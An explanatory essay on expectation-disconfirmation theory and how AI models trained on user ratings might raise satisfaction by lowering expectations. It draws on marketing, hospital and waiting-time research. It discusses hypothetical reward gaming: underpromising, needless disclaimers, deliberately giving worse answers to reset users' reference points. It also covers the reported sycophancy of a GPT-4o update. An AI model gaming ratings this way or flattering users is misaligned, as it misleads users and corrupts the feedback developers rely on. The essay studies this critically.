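# Lowering User Expectations to Raise Reported Satisfaction

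## What does a satisfaction rating compare?

Marketing researchers developed expectation-disconfirmation theory in the 1960s and 1970s to explain satisfaction with consumer goods, and others later applied it to public services, tourism, medical care and software. Its central claim is that people judge an experience partly against what they expected, so two people can receive the same thing and report different satisfaction. This matters for AI assistants because their developers ask users for ratings and use some of them in training.

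Suppose two tenants, Dana and Omar, ask the same assistant whether a landlord may keep part of a deposit to repaint the walls. They get identical answers, which state the general rule correctly but leave out the landlord's deadline for returning the money. Dana last tried a chatbot years ago and expected a vague paragraph. Omar had heard from a colleague that the assistant was as good as a solicitor. Neither notices the missing deadline, and both think the answer is decent, but Dana gives it five stars and Omar gives it three.

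Here are the terms that the theory supplies for this case, with invented scores out of ten.

| Term | Meaning | Dana | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation (E) | What the person predicts, before the experience, that the answer will be like | 4 | 8 |
| Actual quality (Q) | How good the answer is by a standard that does not depend on the person's expectation | 5 | 5 |
| Perceived performance (P) | How good the person judges the answer to have been | 6 | 6 |
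| Disconfirmation (P − E) | The gap between perceived performance and expectation | +2 | −2 |

Actual quality and perceived performance differ here because the answer has an omission that a housing lawyer would mark down but neither tenant can see. Each tenant's expectation is their reference point, the standard against which an outcome looks better or worse. Satisfaction is the resulting feeling, and the rating is the number a person reports for it. Someone who saw only the star ratings would conclude that Dana received the better answer.

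### How Oliver connected the parts

Richard Cardozo opened this line of research in 1965 with a laboratory experiment on how people evaluate a pen. Participants who had made little effort to get the pen liked it less if they had expected a lot of it than if they had expected little. Those who had made a considerable effort showed the opposite pattern. In 1972 Olshavsky and Miller found that people's judgments of a product moved towards their expectations, so high expectations improved its evaluation. Anderson then tested four psychological theories in *Consumer Dissatisfaction* (1973) and found that too wide a gap between high expectations and the product's performance could hurt its evaluation. By the mid-1970s researchers had evidence for both a contrast effect, in which a lower expectation makes the same experience look better, and an assimilation effect, in which a lower expectation makes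 it look worse.

Richard Oliver, a marketing scholar, shifted attention from that dispute to how disconfirmation is measured. Researchers can calculate it by asking people for E and P and subtracting, but the difference adds no information to a statistical model that already contains both. According to *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth* (Schiebler, 2019), Oliver argued in 1977 that researchers should treat disconfirmation as a judgment people make for themselves, and simply ask whether the product was better or worse than expected.

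His second paper, *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), put the pieces together. Oliver took from psychology the idea of an adaptation level, a level that people have grown used to and from which they register departures. The prior expectation plays that part, and satisfaction adds up the expectation and the departure from it. In symbols, with α and β as weights and D for disconfirmation:

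S = αE + βD

The paper also treated satisfaction as a cause of changes in attitude and in the intention to buy. Oliver tested the model in a two-stage field study of flu inoculation, and the results supported it for both inoculated and uninoculated people.

If D = P − E, the equation becomes S = βP + (α − β)E. Lowering expectation therefore raises satisfaction when β is larger than α and reduces it when α is larger. With β = 0.7 and α = 0.3, which are again invented values, each extra point of perceived performance adds 0.7 to satisfaction, and each point taken off the expectation adds 0.4.

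This substitution goes further than Oliver did, because he held that disconfirmation, when researchers ask about it directly, has no necessary relation to the prior expectation. Schiebler objects that Oliver also described people as comparing performance with their initial expectations, which amounts to subtraction and implies that a higher expectation should mean a lower D. A second objection in the thesis matters more in practice. Someone who says afterwards that a service was better than expected is comparing it with the expectation they now remember, which may differ from the one they had beforehand.

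Researchers have measured disconfirmation loosely. *Expectancy-disconfirmation and consumer satisfaction* (Schiebler, Lee and Brodbeck, 2025) combined several decades of studies, 125 of which asked about disconfirmation directly. According to the paper's appendix, *Quantification and Moderator Analysis of Different Types of Disconfirmation Scales*, 58 of these used a scale that ran from worse to better than expected. One, for example, asked restaurant guests to rate the receptionist from 1, much worse than expected, to 7, much better. Another 53 had at least one item that covered only part of that range, such as whether people agreed that a service was better than they had expected. The remaining 14 reported too little to classify. Full-range scales correlated with satisfaction at .59 and partial-range scales at .64, a difference that could be due to chance.

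Those high correlations are less impressive than they look. A customer who ticks "much better than expected" has nearly said that they liked the product, and Schiebler had already concluded in 2019 that disconfirmation and satisfaction were barely distinct in the data. When both answers come from one questionnaire, the correlation cannot establish that the expectation affected satisfaction. Experiments that set the expectation and hold the product fixed are much better evidence.

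Anol Bhattacherjee applied the theory to information systems in 2001, with a model of why people keep using a system after first trying it. Users rated how far their experience had confirmed their expectations, and the model linked that confirmation to satisfaction and satisfaction to the intention to continue. Later researchers reused his wording in their own surveys, including the item saying that most of one's expectations "were confirmed". TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory*, an entry in an online guide to information systems theories, lists his work among more than a dozen studies of software and online services that draw on Oliver. For an assistant that someone consults every day, continued use is a more natural outcome to study than a purchase. Daily use also keeps expectations changing, since each conversation helps set the expectation for the next.

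### What will happen and what should happen

So far "expectation" has meant a prediction, but people also hold views about what a service ought to deliver. Researchers call the first kind predictive expectations and the second normative expectations. The 2025 appendix defines predictive expectations as consumers' predictions of what an offering is going to deliver, and ties normative expectations to a standard such as desires, norms or equity.

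The distinction answers an old objection to the theory. If a traveller books a hotel she expects to be dirty, and it is dirty, the hotel has met her expectation, yet nobody would predict that she would be satisfied. TheorizeIt describes this as the root of a major debate in marketing, and notes that researchers have proposed desires, ideals, equity and past experience as alternative standards. A normative standard resolves the problem, because the hotel was still worse than it should have been.

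A message can therefore change one expectation without changing the other. If the assistant had told Omar that it sometimes gets tenancy law wrong, he would probably have predicted a weaker answer. He might still have thought that a product sold as a legal helper ought to get the law right, and the warning would not have raised his rating if he judged the answer by that standard. If the assistant had instead told him that no software can fairly be held to a solicitor's standard, it could have changed his norm and made him more forgiving, even if his prediction stayed the same.

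*Don't try harder* reports something like the second pattern in a field experiment with 1,254 customers of a large European airline. The experiment concerned a common kind of service failure that managers could not fully prevent. Some customers received an "inoculation", a message meant to prepare them for such a failure, and their satisfaction fell less when one occurred. Their expectations of the airline's performance did not change. A shift in what customers felt they were owed would explain this, but so would other things, such as customers already having an excuse for the airline in mind. Still, the result shows that a message can protect the rating without lowering the prediction.

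Much of the older evidence cannot separate the two standards. The coders for the 2025 meta-analysis marked many of its studies as ambiguous because the questions did not make clear whether people were reporting what they had predicted or what they had wanted. A low rating of an assistant is ambiguous in the same way, and no one asks the user which standard they used.

### How ratings reach the training of an assistant

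Companies usually have users rate an AI system by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, giving it stars, filling in a short survey, or choosing the better of two answers to the same question. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a survey to study the AI-written overviews that an unnamed company's search engine places above its ordinary results. A card under the overview asked people to rate their satisfaction with it on a five-point scale and, if they were satisfied or dissatisfied, to say why. The data set covers 6,589 queries from about 5,400 users. Each record includes the query, the overview, the search results, the user's behaviour and the score, but not what the user expected.

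Expectations affect these methods differently. A person choosing between two answers brings the same prior expectations to both, so those expectations cannot favour either one, although a modest opening line in one answer could still sway the choice. A thumb or star rating applies to a single answer and is affected by all the user's expectations, including any set by what the assistant said about itself earlier in the conversation. With all these methods, users usually rate the answer before learning how the advice turned out. Omar, for example, will find out about the deadline only later, and he may never find out.

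Ratings then enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. Developers cannot put a human in front of every one of the huge number of answers that training generates, so they first fit a second model, the reward model, to the ratings they have. It takes a question and an answer and returns a score r. For side-by-side choices, the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

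Pr(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the choices people made. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wang and colleagues also built a predictor of satisfaction, but they used it to estimate how users felt, not to train the overviews.

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using user ratings as part of the reward. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI runs reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, which cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a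 signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The checks before release relied on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, all of which looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no release test for sycophancy, went with the user data and later called that decision wrong. The episode is limited evidence about thumbs data in particular, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI said only that each change "may have played a part", and it did not publish how much weight each signal had. It found that the model agreed too much, and did not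 report that the model had played down its own abilities.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help with advice that users like at first and that fails a month later. But users who have learned over months to expect little can also report high long-term satisfaction.

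Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A satisfaction rating is especially exposed to this because it depends on both perceived performance and expectations, and better answers raise it only through perceived performance. With the invented weights from earlier, raising perceived performance by one point adds 0.7 to the rating. Lowering expectations by 1.75 points adds the same 0.7 without improving the answer. Training can't favor the first method, because the reward model receives the question and the answer but not the user's expectation. If a phrase lowers what users expect and their ratings go up, the reward model scores the phrase higher, just as it would a correct deadline.

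## How does lowering an expectation change the rating?

In the example, Dana and Omar both judged the answer's performance at 6 out of 10, but an expectation can also change that judgment. If Dana's low expectation had made the answer look weaker to her, her rating would have lost some or all of its advantage over Omar's. Lowering an expectation can therefore raise a rating through the contrast effect and also lower it by making the performance look worse, and the rating rises only if the contrast effect is larger.

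### Contrast and assimilation

Businesses often lower expectations to benefit from the contrast effect. Kopalle and Lehmann (2006), in *Setting Quality Expectations When Entering a Market*, mention restaurants that exaggerate the wait for a table and airlines that overstate travel time. Other people try to raise expectations. *When Do Customers Get What They Expect?* gives the examples of doctors who hang their diplomas on the wall and hosts who praise a speaker before the talk. They rely on assimilation, in which perception moves towards the expectation.

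Schiebler describes two explanations of assimilation. The first comes from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. People feel tension when something they chose turns out worse than they expected, and they reduce that tension by judging their choice more kindly. The second is that people treat an expectation as a hypothesis and mostly notice evidence that confirms it. For example, a user who expects an assistant to get the law wrong reads a cautious sentence as evasive, while a more hopeful user reads it as careful.

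If dissonance causes most assimilation, a low forecast does little to lower the rating, because a result that beats the expectation confirms that the person chose well and leaves no tension to reduce. Dissonance can explain why a boast improves perceived performance, but not why a modest forecast would damage it. Confirmation-seeking explains both. Schiebler suggests that dissonance theory could also cover modest forecasts if some people dislike having predicted wrongly in either direction, but found no research on that case.

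Assimilation should also be weaker when people can check what they received. *When Do Customers Get What They Expect?* distinguishes people who examine an experience in detail from those who rely on what they already believed. One of its studies surveyed 327 cinema customers before and after a film. Expectations affected perceived performance less among those who said they notice mismatches or like to decide exactly what is good and bad. That study relied on people's descriptions of their own habits, but a restaurant simulation that varied the ability to evaluate gave a similar result. Anderson and Sullivan (1993), in *The Antecedents and Consequences of Customer Satisfaction for Firms*, analysed a survey of 22,300 customers in Sweden and found that disconfirmation was more likely when quality was easy to evaluate.

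By this reasoning, a programmer who runs the assistant's code should show little assimilation, and a tenant who can't check the law should show more.

### Both effects in one model

Let a be the strength of assimilation, from 0 to 1. Perceived performance is then a mixture of actual quality and expectation:

P = (1 − a)Q + aE

At a = 0 the user perceives the answer's actual quality, and at a = 1 the user perceives only what they expected. The formula leaves out faults that users can't see whatever they expect, such as the missing deadline in the tenants' answer. Satisfaction depends on three things:

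S = bE·E + bP·P + bD·(P − E)

Here bE is the weight on the expectation itself, since a hopeful customer may report a better experience simply for being hopeful. bP is the weight on perceived performance, which had no separate term in Oliver's equation. It is included because people like a good answer whatever they expected. bD is the weight on disconfirmation, the term that captures the contrast effect.

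Substituting the first equation into the second and collecting the terms gives:

S = (1 − a)(bP + bD)·Q + [bE + a·bP − (1 − a)·bD]·E

Lowering the expectation raises satisfaction only when the square bracket is negative, which means:

(1 − a)·bD > bE + a·bP

The left side is the gain in satisfaction from lowering the expectation by one point. Perceived performance falls by a points, so disconfirmation grows by only 1 − a points, each of which adds bD to satisfaction. The right side is the loss in satisfaction, which is bE directly plus bP for each of the a points by which perceived performance falls.

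If, for example, bE = 0.1, bP = 0.4 and bD = 0.5, then S is 5 when the user expects a perfect answer and finds it perfect, so S behaves roughly like a star rating. Suppose Dana asks for a cover letter and gets one of quality 6, with faults she can see.

| Assimilation (a) | Expectation (E) | Perceived performance (P) | Disconfirmation (P − E) | Satisfaction (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 6.0 | 0 | 3.00 |
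| 0.2 | 4 | 5.6 | +1.6 | 3.44 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6.0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4.8 | +0.8 | 2.72 |

Lowering Dana's expectation by two points raises her rating by 0.44 when assimilation is weak and lowers it by 0.28 when assimilation is strong (a = 0.6). She is pleasantly surprised in both cases, because P is above E, but when assimilation is strong the surprise is too small to make up for how much worse the letter looks to her. The effect changes sign at a = (bD − bE)/(bP + bD), which is about 0.44 with these weights.

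That threshold depends on weights that nobody knows for AI assistants. In Anderson and Sullivan's model, expectations affect satisfaction only through perceived quality and disconfirmation, so bE is zero, which would raise the threshold here to 0.56. Schiebler points out that if the two weights in Oliver's equation are equal, the expectation cancels out and satisfaction depends only on perceived performance. Lowering expectations could then never help, and it would hurt if there were any assimilation.

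Assimilation also reduces how much better work raises satisfaction. One extra point of actual quality adds 0.72 to satisfaction at a = 0.2 but only 0.36 at a = 0.6. Ratings from users who can't judge an answer are therefore a weak signal of its quality, whatever the assistant says about itself.

Survey correlations are a poor way to estimate a. Schiebler's meta-analysis found that expectations and satisfaction correlated at .29 across 82 samples, which suggests that assimilation usually dominates. But people tend to expect more of services that are better, and that alone would produce a positive correlation even if lowering the expectation raised every individual's rating. The correlation was smaller (.18) in the 26 experiments in the data, and some of those may have varied performance rather than expectations. Expectations correlated more strongly with satisfaction for services (.33) than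 for products (.23). Schiebler takes this as a sign that assimilation is stronger when quality is hard to judge, which fits the cinema result.

The strength of assimilation may also depend on the size of the gap. Anderson proposed in 1973 that people assimilate small differences between expectation and performance and exaggerate large ones. Suppose a is 0.6 when the expectation is within two points of actual quality and 0.2 beyond that. Dana's satisfaction with her letter is then 2.86 if she expects a 5, 2.72 if she expects a 4 and 3.66 if she expects a 3. Lowering her expectation from 5 to 4 reduces her rating, but lowering it to 3 raises it. The sudden jump is artificial, but an experiment that tested only a small change in expectation could miss such an effect or get its direction wrong.

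### Shortfalls count for more than surprises

In the model so far, a point below the expectation matters as much as a point above it. Under loss aversion, part of psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, falling short of a reference point hurts more than exceeding it by the same amount pleases. Anderson and Sullivan found this pattern among the Swedish customers. Schiebler also lists a study that followed 1,113 users of information-sharing software, in which falling short of expectations had a larger effect than exceeding them.

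With a = 0, actual quality at 6 and shortfalls counted double, Dana's satisfaction is 2.1 if she expects a 7, 3.0 if she expects a 6 and 3.4 if she expects a 5. Lowering her inflated expectation of 7 to an accurate 6 adds 0.9, while lowering it again to 5 adds only 0.4. Much of the benefit of "managing expectations" may therefore come from no longer overpromising, which doesn't require underpromising.

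With loss aversion and assimilation combined, lowering an expectation that is above actual quality raises satisfaction if a is below about 0.64. Lowering an expectation that is already below actual quality raises satisfaction only if a is below 0.44, as before. Between those two values, an accurate expectation gives the highest satisfaction, a result that neither effect produces alone. At a = 0.5, for example, S is 2.8 at E = 7, 3.0 at E = 6 and 2.95 at E = 5. If assimilation is moderate, an assistant that learned only to maximise ratings would get the highest ratings by describing itself accurately.

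Anderson also considered the possibility that people dislike any mismatch with their expectations, whether the product is better or worse than they expected. Schiebler cites a study of 1,143 users of human resources software that found evidence for this. If the same is true of assistants, setting expectations below actual quality would lower ratings even without assimilation.

So far the quality of Dana's letter has been known, but an assistant usually can't be sure how well it will do. Suppose the quality will be 5 or 7 with equal probability, and again a = 0. If the assistant forecasts the average, 6, Dana's satisfaction averages 2.75, which is less than the 3.0 she would report if the quality were certain to be 6. Because of loss aversion, falling a point short of the forecast lowers her satisfaction more than exceeding it by a point raises it. A forecast of 5 raises the average to 3.4.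 Lowering the forecast from 6 to 5 therefore adds 0.65, compared with 0.4 when the quality is certain to be 6.

Lower forecasts can also reduce use, because people who expect little may not use the product. This trade-off is central to Kopalle and Lehmann's model of a company entering a market, in which advertising higher quality brings more first-time buyers but fewer repeat purchases. Suppose the assistant loses use equivalent to 0.5 for each point taken off the forecast. If the quality is certain to be 6, the best forecast is 6, because lowering it to 5 would gain only 0.4. If the quality could be 5 or 7, the best forecast is 5.

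Suppose p is the probability that the outcome falls short of the forecast. With the same weights, lowering the forecast by one point adds 0.4 + 0.5p to average satisfaction and subtracts 0.5. These effects balance when p is 0.2, so the best forecast is one that the outcome will fall short of one time in five. Without loss aversion, the gain would be 0.4 however uncertain the outcome was, so there would be no reason for a safety margin.

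A margin like this does not have to mislead anyone. An assistant that says "at least a 5, about four times in five" is making a calibrated forecast if that matches its record. If it says "expect a 5" when it estimates a 6, it is underpromising, though the rating may be the same in both cases.

### Expectations change with repeated use

A person who uses an assistant every day soon has better evidence about it than anything it says about itself. In Kopalle and Lehmann's model, customers enter the second period with an expectation that mixes their old one with the quality they experienced:

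new E = w·E + (1 − w)·Q

Here w is the weight on the old expectation. Suppose w is 0.5, a is 0 and every answer has quality 6. A user who starts by expecting a 4 expects a 5 next time, then 5.5, then 5.75. Satisfaction starts at 3.8 and falls to 3.4, 3.2 and 3.1, approaching the 3.0 that an accurate forecast would have produced from the start. The user may report declining satisfaction with a product that hasn't changed. To keep the first gain, the assistant would have to lower the expectation again before every conversation.

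Assimilation slows this correction. If users learn from the performance they perceived, and a low expectation pulls that perception down, they learn too little from each good answer. With a = 0.6 and the same w, the gap between expectation and actual quality shrinks by only a fifth with each conversation. At that strength of assimilation, the low expectation reduces satisfaction until the gap closes. If users can't easily check an assistant's answers, the effect of an unnecessary disclaimer could last for months.

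Users also learn how much to trust the speaker. Kopalle and Lehmann treat the initial expectation as a weighted average of the advertised quality and what customers know from other sources, such as reviews and reputation. If customers give the advertised quality a weight of 0.5, a company must misstate it by two points to move the expectation by one, or by ten points if they have learned to give it a weight of only 0.1.

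Kopalle and Lehmann found that overstating quality was generally the better policy for a new entrant, especially if customers relied little on its advertising. Understating could be better when customers took the claims at face value, reacted strongly to the gap between quality and expectation, and would provide most of the profit through later purchases. Many established assistants arguably fit that last description. But the model covers only two periods and fixes in advance how much weight customers give to advertising, so it can't show a company losing credibility by underpromising for years.

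An assistant could lose credibility quite quickly. Suppose it always forecasts two points below its real estimate, and its regular users have worked this out. When it forecasts 4, they expect 6 and get 6, so the understatement has no effect on the rating. If it later forecasts 4 as its real estimate, users still expect 6 but get 4. With shortfalls counted double, their satisfaction is 0.2, compared with 2.0 if they had believed the forecast. The assistant could forecast 2 to make them expect 4, but its users would then have to learn a new adjustment.

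### When customers remember the best offer

People may not average their experiences as Kopalle and Lehmann's formula assumes. Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025), in *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, worked with a large American online home decor retailer that emailed its customers a daily coupon for 10, 12, 15, 17 or 20 percent off. In their theoretical model, a customer's reference point is the best coupon of the last ℓ days, where ℓ is the length of the customer's memory. For any given coupon today, the better the remembered coupon, the less likely the customer is to buy.

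In this example, a customer remembers three days, and a shop can offer 10 or 20 percent off a $100 order. The probabilities below are invented.

| Best coupon in the last three days | Chance of buying with 10% off today | Chance of buying with 20% off today |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 20% | 1% | 2% |

Offering a 10 percent coupon every day earns an average of $1.80 a day, and offering a 20 percent coupon every day earns $1.60. Alternating the two earns only $1.25, because the customer still remembers the last 20 percent coupon and is never impressed by the next. Three days of 10 percent followed by one day of 20 percent earns about $2.28 a day. The 10 percent days earn little, but they last just long enough for the customer to forget the previous 20 percent coupon.

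Baek and colleagues proved that the shop in their model can always maximise long-run revenue with a policy that makes each new offer ℓ times if it is worse than the previous one and once if it is better. With more than two coupon values, the cycle can have several steps, and for some customers the best policy is to make the same offer every day.

The evidence for the memory assumption comes from 150,000 customers who received coupons at random for 11 days. Customers generally bought less after a better recent coupon, and the best recent coupon predicted purchases better than the average did. When the best coupon of the past five days was one of the two smaller values instead of one of the two larger, the purchase rate was 70 percent higher on days with a small coupon and 56 percent higher on days with a large one. But when only the past three days were counted, the differences were 7 percent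 and −1 percent. The figures for longer memories are based on few purchases, because customers bought nothing on more than 99.9 percent of the days in the data and a run of seven small coupons would occur by chance only once in 128 times.

The retailer never tried the optimal cycle. It deployed a simpler algorithm that raised revenue by 4.5 percent in a trial on 20 million customers, but that gain came from personalising coupons in general. Late in 2024 the company decided to send everyone the biggest discount every day.

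The memory rule carries over most directly to assistants. If users compare each answer with the best one they have had lately, an outstanding answer will lower the ratings of the ordinary ones that follow. With a = 0 and shortfalls counted double, a user who remembers an answer of quality 9 reports satisfaction of 0.3 with each answer of quality 6 until the 9 drops out of memory. Under the averaging formula, the user's expectation would begin to fall after one conversation.

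The cycle of poor and good offers works badly for an assistant because, unlike a shop, which makes more on each sale when its offer is poor, an assistant gains nothing from a poor answer. Suppose an assistant that can always produce an answer of quality 6 deliberately gives three of quality 4 and then one of quality 6, to a user who remembers the best of the last three. Average satisfaction is 1.1, compared with 3.0 for giving a 6 every time. Earlier theoretical work that Baek and colleagues review also found no need to vary prices when customers are loss-averse. Rationing good answers would make more sense for a company that counts the computing cost of each one, since poor answers would then save it money.

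Baek and colleagues' result also depends on planning over the long run. A reward model that scores one answer at a time does not reward lowering the standard by which users will judge next week's answers. Yet the retailer's deployed algorithm, which optimized only the next day's revenue, tended to send worse coupons to people who had just received good ones, because it predicted from their recent coupons that they would respond less to another. An assistant that remembers past conversations would have similar information about its users. It could also change their expectations with a sentence, which would sacrifice far less than a discount or a deliberately bad answer.

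## Does lowering expectations work with customers, patients and audiences?

Waiting times are convenient for testing whether lowering expectations works, because a company can change the wait it announces without changing the queue, and customers can check the estimate against their actual wait. Here, customers with lower expectations expect a longer wait, so a company underpromises by overstating the wait.

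Businesses behave as if lowering expectations works. For *Influencing audience satisfaction by manipulating expectations* (2007), Shepperd, Sweeny and Cherry phoned a regional telephone company's customer-service line on 20 days and timed the wait. The recorded message gave an average wait of 252 seconds, but the real average was 220, so the message overstated it by 14.5 percent. They then watched hostesses at four chain restaurants in Florida quote waits to 96 parties. The average quote was 41.9 minutes and the average wait was 37.1, an overstatement of 12.9 percent.

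The telephone company may have had an innocent reason, since callers who give up shorten the queue for everyone else. Staff at one restaurant were more open about their reasons. Of 20 employees, 18 said they had purposely overestimated a wait, and none said they had purposely underestimated one. Eight said a manager had advised them to overestimate. Of the 17 who gave a reason, seven mentioned customers' feelings, and six of those wanted to avoid anger rather than to please customers.

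In the last of the four studies, 42 restaurant hosts and hostesses imagined a Saturday night when the wait would average 20 minutes but could be anything from 10 to 30. Asked for a single number, they quoted 24 minutes on average. They also predicted how a couple would feel towards them on a scale from 1 (angry) to 9 (happy), and gave 7.7 for a table that came ten minutes early and 3.6 for one that came ten minutes late. None of the four studies measured customer satisfaction, so they are good evidence that people manipulate expectations and believe it works, but no evidence that customers respond as the staff predicted.

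### Padded estimates in an emergency department

*Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments* (Ansari, Debo and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct field test, at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago. The researchers built a machine-learning model that predicted how long each patient would wait, and gave patients one of three estimates from it. The median estimate was the time within which half of similar patients would see a doctor. The 70th and 90th percentile estimates were the times within which 70% and 90% would. The middle column below follows from these definitions if the model's predictions were accurate.

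| Estimate the patient received | Chance of waiting longer than the estimate | Effect on satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 50% | None |
| 70th percentile | 30% | Largest gain |
| 90th percentile | 10% | Smaller gain |

This design separates the effect of announcing a wait from the effect of overstating it. According to Tuck School of Business' *How to Boost Patient Satisfaction in Emergency Departments*, patients who received an estimate reported 21 percent higher satisfaction on average. The median estimate produced no gain, so if the three groups given estimates were about the same size, the two padded estimates raised satisfaction by about 31 percent on average. DePaul University's *Emergency Room Patients’ Satisfaction Grows When They Are Given Wait Times*, an earlier account of the project, put the gain at 18 percent and attributed it to announcing any delay, but the later breakdown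 doesn't support that explanation.

Honest information may still be valuable to patients. An estimate can calm people by removing uncertainty. The median estimate may have done so while disappointing the half of patients who waited longer than they were told, and these two effects could cancel out.

Ansari and colleagues explain the results with an "initial effect" and an "end effect". A long estimate lowers satisfaction when patients hear it and while they wait, but it makes the actual wait seem better at the end. They assume patients are loss-averse about the end effect.

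A little algebra shows what the result implies. Suppose each minute by which the wait beats the estimate adds g to satisfaction, each minute beyond the estimate subtracts 2g, and each extra minute announced costs c at the start. If p is the share of patients who wait longer than the estimate, adding a minute to it brings g to the others and 2g to them:

average gain = (1 − p)g + 2pg = (1 + p)g

The best estimate is the one at which this gain equals c. The 70th percentile did better than both the median and the 90th, so the best p is probably between 0.1 and 0.5, which puts c between 1.1g and 1.5g. The factor of 2 is invented, but c is larger than g for any degree of loss aversion. So a hospital that could predict every wait exactly would reduce satisfaction by padding its estimates, because each added minute would lower it more at the start of the wait than it raised it at the end.

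The restaurant hosts seem to have arrived at much the same margin by experience. If every wait between 10 and 30 minutes is equally likely, their average quote of 24 minutes is the 70th percentile. In the observed restaurants, 71 of the 96 parties were seated no later than the hostess had said.

DePaul University also reports that hospital patients who waited longer than they had been told to expect were more dissatisfied than patients who waited just as long after hearing an overestimate. Because the waits were equal, this is a clear contrast effect, but it isn't evidence of loss aversion, since any comparison with the estimate would produce it.

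A long estimate could persuade impatient patients to leave, so the ratings would miss some of the people most likely to complain. The gain may also fade, because Debo, one of the researchers, expects patients to catch on. If a hospital always adds 30 minutes, they can subtract 30 minutes. Most people rarely visit an emergency department, so they would learn this more slowly than people who use a service every day. The hospital still has a financial reason to keep adding time, because Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, bases part of its payments on patients' ratings.

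### An estimate makes a late service worse

Customers who are given no estimated wait still have an expectation, usually based on past experience. In *The clock is ticking—Or is it?*, Caruelle, Lervik-Olsen and Gustafsson (2023) compared such expectations with those set by an estimate, in an experiment with 301 people recruited online. Participants imagined queuing at a grocery store, which displayed an estimated wait for half of them and nothing for the rest. They were then told they had waited five minutes less than they expected, five minutes more, or exactly as long, and rated their satisfaction with the wait on a scale up to 100.

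| Source of the expectation | Five minutes shorter | As long as expected | Five minutes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's own experience | 80.4 | 57.0 | 44.9 |
| The store's estimate | 82.5 | 70.7 | 42.4 |

Without an estimate, a pleasant surprise added 23 points and a delay took away only 12, the opposite of loss aversion. Caruelle and colleagues attribute this to people valuing their time flexibly. Customers who lose a few minutes tell themselves they could not have done much with them, while those who gain a few minutes have no reason to play them down. With an estimate, a pleasant surprise added 12 points and a delay took away 28. Customers given an estimate were also more inclined to say that the store had broken its promise (4.3 against 3.1 on a seven-point scale).

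The two rows differ mostly in the middle column. A store that gave an estimate and met it scored nearly 14 points higher than a store that said nothing and happened to match the customer's guess, while the early and late scores hardly differed between rows. So a store gets most of the benefit of an estimate by meeting it. Beating the estimate raises the score somewhat, but stores that pad their estimates and stores that give accurate ones score much closer to each other than either does to stores that run late.

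Uncertainty affects the result here too. Suppose the wait is five minutes shorter than the middle estimate half the time and five minutes longer the other half. If customers respond only to the gap between the estimated and actual wait, announcing the middle estimate gives scores of 82.5 and 42.4, an average of about 62. If the store adds five minutes to the estimate, the longer waits match it and the score never falls below about 71. This ignores any annoyance at hearing the longer estimate, which the emergency-department results suggest is considerable.

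For satisfaction with the whole visit, the difference between the two sources was smaller. It was not statistically significant in this experiment, but it was in three similar ones. Caruelle and colleagues also asked 200 store managers which matters more to customers, and 91 percent said that waiting longer than expected matters more than waiting less than expected. That was true of stores that announce a wait but not of stores that don't.

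In two further studies, people actually waited in a fast-food chain's online chat for an agent, which was a chatbot the researchers had built. In one of these studies, which had 191 participants after exclusions, the wait was 92, 237 or 382 seconds. The researchers chose 237 seconds because an earlier group had expected to wait that long on average. Compared with the 237-second wait, the shorter wait raised satisfaction with the wait by 23 points out of 100, and the longer one lowered it by 10. Satisfaction with the whole experience rose by 14 points with the shorter wait and fell by 9 with the longer one.

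This experiment is weaker evidence about lowering expectations than it might seem, because the researchers changed the wait and left the expectation alone. *Dual Perspectives of Customer Wait Time Perception* (2026), a meta-analysis, traces conflicting accounts of waiting to two models. In one, customers compare the wait with what they expected, and in the other, the wait is a psychological burden in itself. A shorter wait pleases people under either model. The experiment also dropped more than a third of its recruits, mostly because they had done something else while they waited, as real customers often do.

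The other chat study asked each of 439 participants how long they expected to wait, then gave them one of 15 waits, from half a minute to seven and a half minutes. Satisfaction rose by 34 points as the wait fell from the expected length to nothing, and fell by 17 when the wait was twice as long as expected. Once the wait was more than 262 percent longer than expected, satisfaction dropped at an accelerating rate. For a two-minute wait, the fitted curve predicts a score of about 60 from someone who expected four minutes and about 45 from someone who expected two. Lower expectations may not have caused that difference, because participants brought their expectations with them and people who expect long waits may already be more patient.

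### Exceeding a promise and keeping it

The grocery customers gave unusually high ratings to an estimate that turned out to be right. Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley had found something similar in 2014 in experiments on promises between people. According to PsyPost's *Just keep your promises*, participants in one experiment recalled a broken promise, a kept one and an exceeded one, and rated how happy they were with the promise-maker's behavior. They were barely happier when a promise was exceeded than when it was kept.

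Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* charts participants' ratings on a scale from −5 to 5. At the time, they rated a broken promise about −3, a kept one 4 and an exceeded one 3. Looking back later, they gave −2, 3 and 3.5. Keeping a promise rather than breaking it therefore raised the initial rating by about seven points, while exceeding it lowered the rating by about one. The abstract, reposted as CME Outfitters' *Keep your promises but don't exceed them*, covers experiments with hypothetical, recalled and actual promises. It attributes the pattern to people overvaluing kept promises, because a final experiment found no sign that they undervalued exceeded ones.

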